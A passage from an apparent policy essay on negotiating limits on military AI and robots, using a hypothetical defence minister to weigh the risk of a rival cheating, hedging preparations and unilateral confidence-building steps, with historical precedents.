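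The rival's command rules matter less to the minister than the number of machines it has, because those rules mainly affect who could seize power in the rival's own country. She can enforce her own command rules without the rival's consent. However, better software could make the same number of machines much more dangerous, and she would have to rely on spies, exercises and combat elsewhere to learn about such improvements.

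### If the talks are a cover for cheating

Critics of such talks can point to the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention did not provide for inspections. The minister's rival might likewise use negotiations to keep her waiting while it builds military AI.

The danger of cheating depends on how large a lead the rival could gain. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching the rival after it has gained a quarter of its possible lead, and a national leader then starts to rush. Her expected harm is 2.5 if the rival keeps the agreement, 3.3 if it cheats, and 3.0 with no agreement, so she should sign unless she thinks the chance of cheating is above about 60%. But if a full lead would raise her chance of defeat by ten percentage points instead of one, she should refuse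 once the chance of cheating passes about 11%. People who expect a lead in AI to compound therefore have good reason to be suspicious of talks.

She can make cheating less rewarding by preparing to catch up. While the talks continue, she can buy missile defences and undersea drones, keep one experimental robot company and pay a factory to stay ready. If these steps let her equip her brigades in one year instead of three, a rival that cheated would have less time to use its lead. She should also tell the rival in advance what would make her speed up, such as 1,000 undeclared robots in working units. She should suspect cheating if the rival keeps postponing visits to the same factory, or dismisses far more infantry than its declared robots could replace.

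If the talks fail, the minister still has these preparations, and her three keys, inspections and limits on machines near the capital don't require the rival's consent. She can also make a limited offer without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts about a week later. Neither side could fully check the other's cuts, and doubts about Russia's cuts lasted for years. The minister could start with something easier to reverse, such as keeping her experimental company 200 kilometres from the border for six months and inviting the rival to do the same. If satellites show the rival's robots moving closer, she can bring the company back within days.
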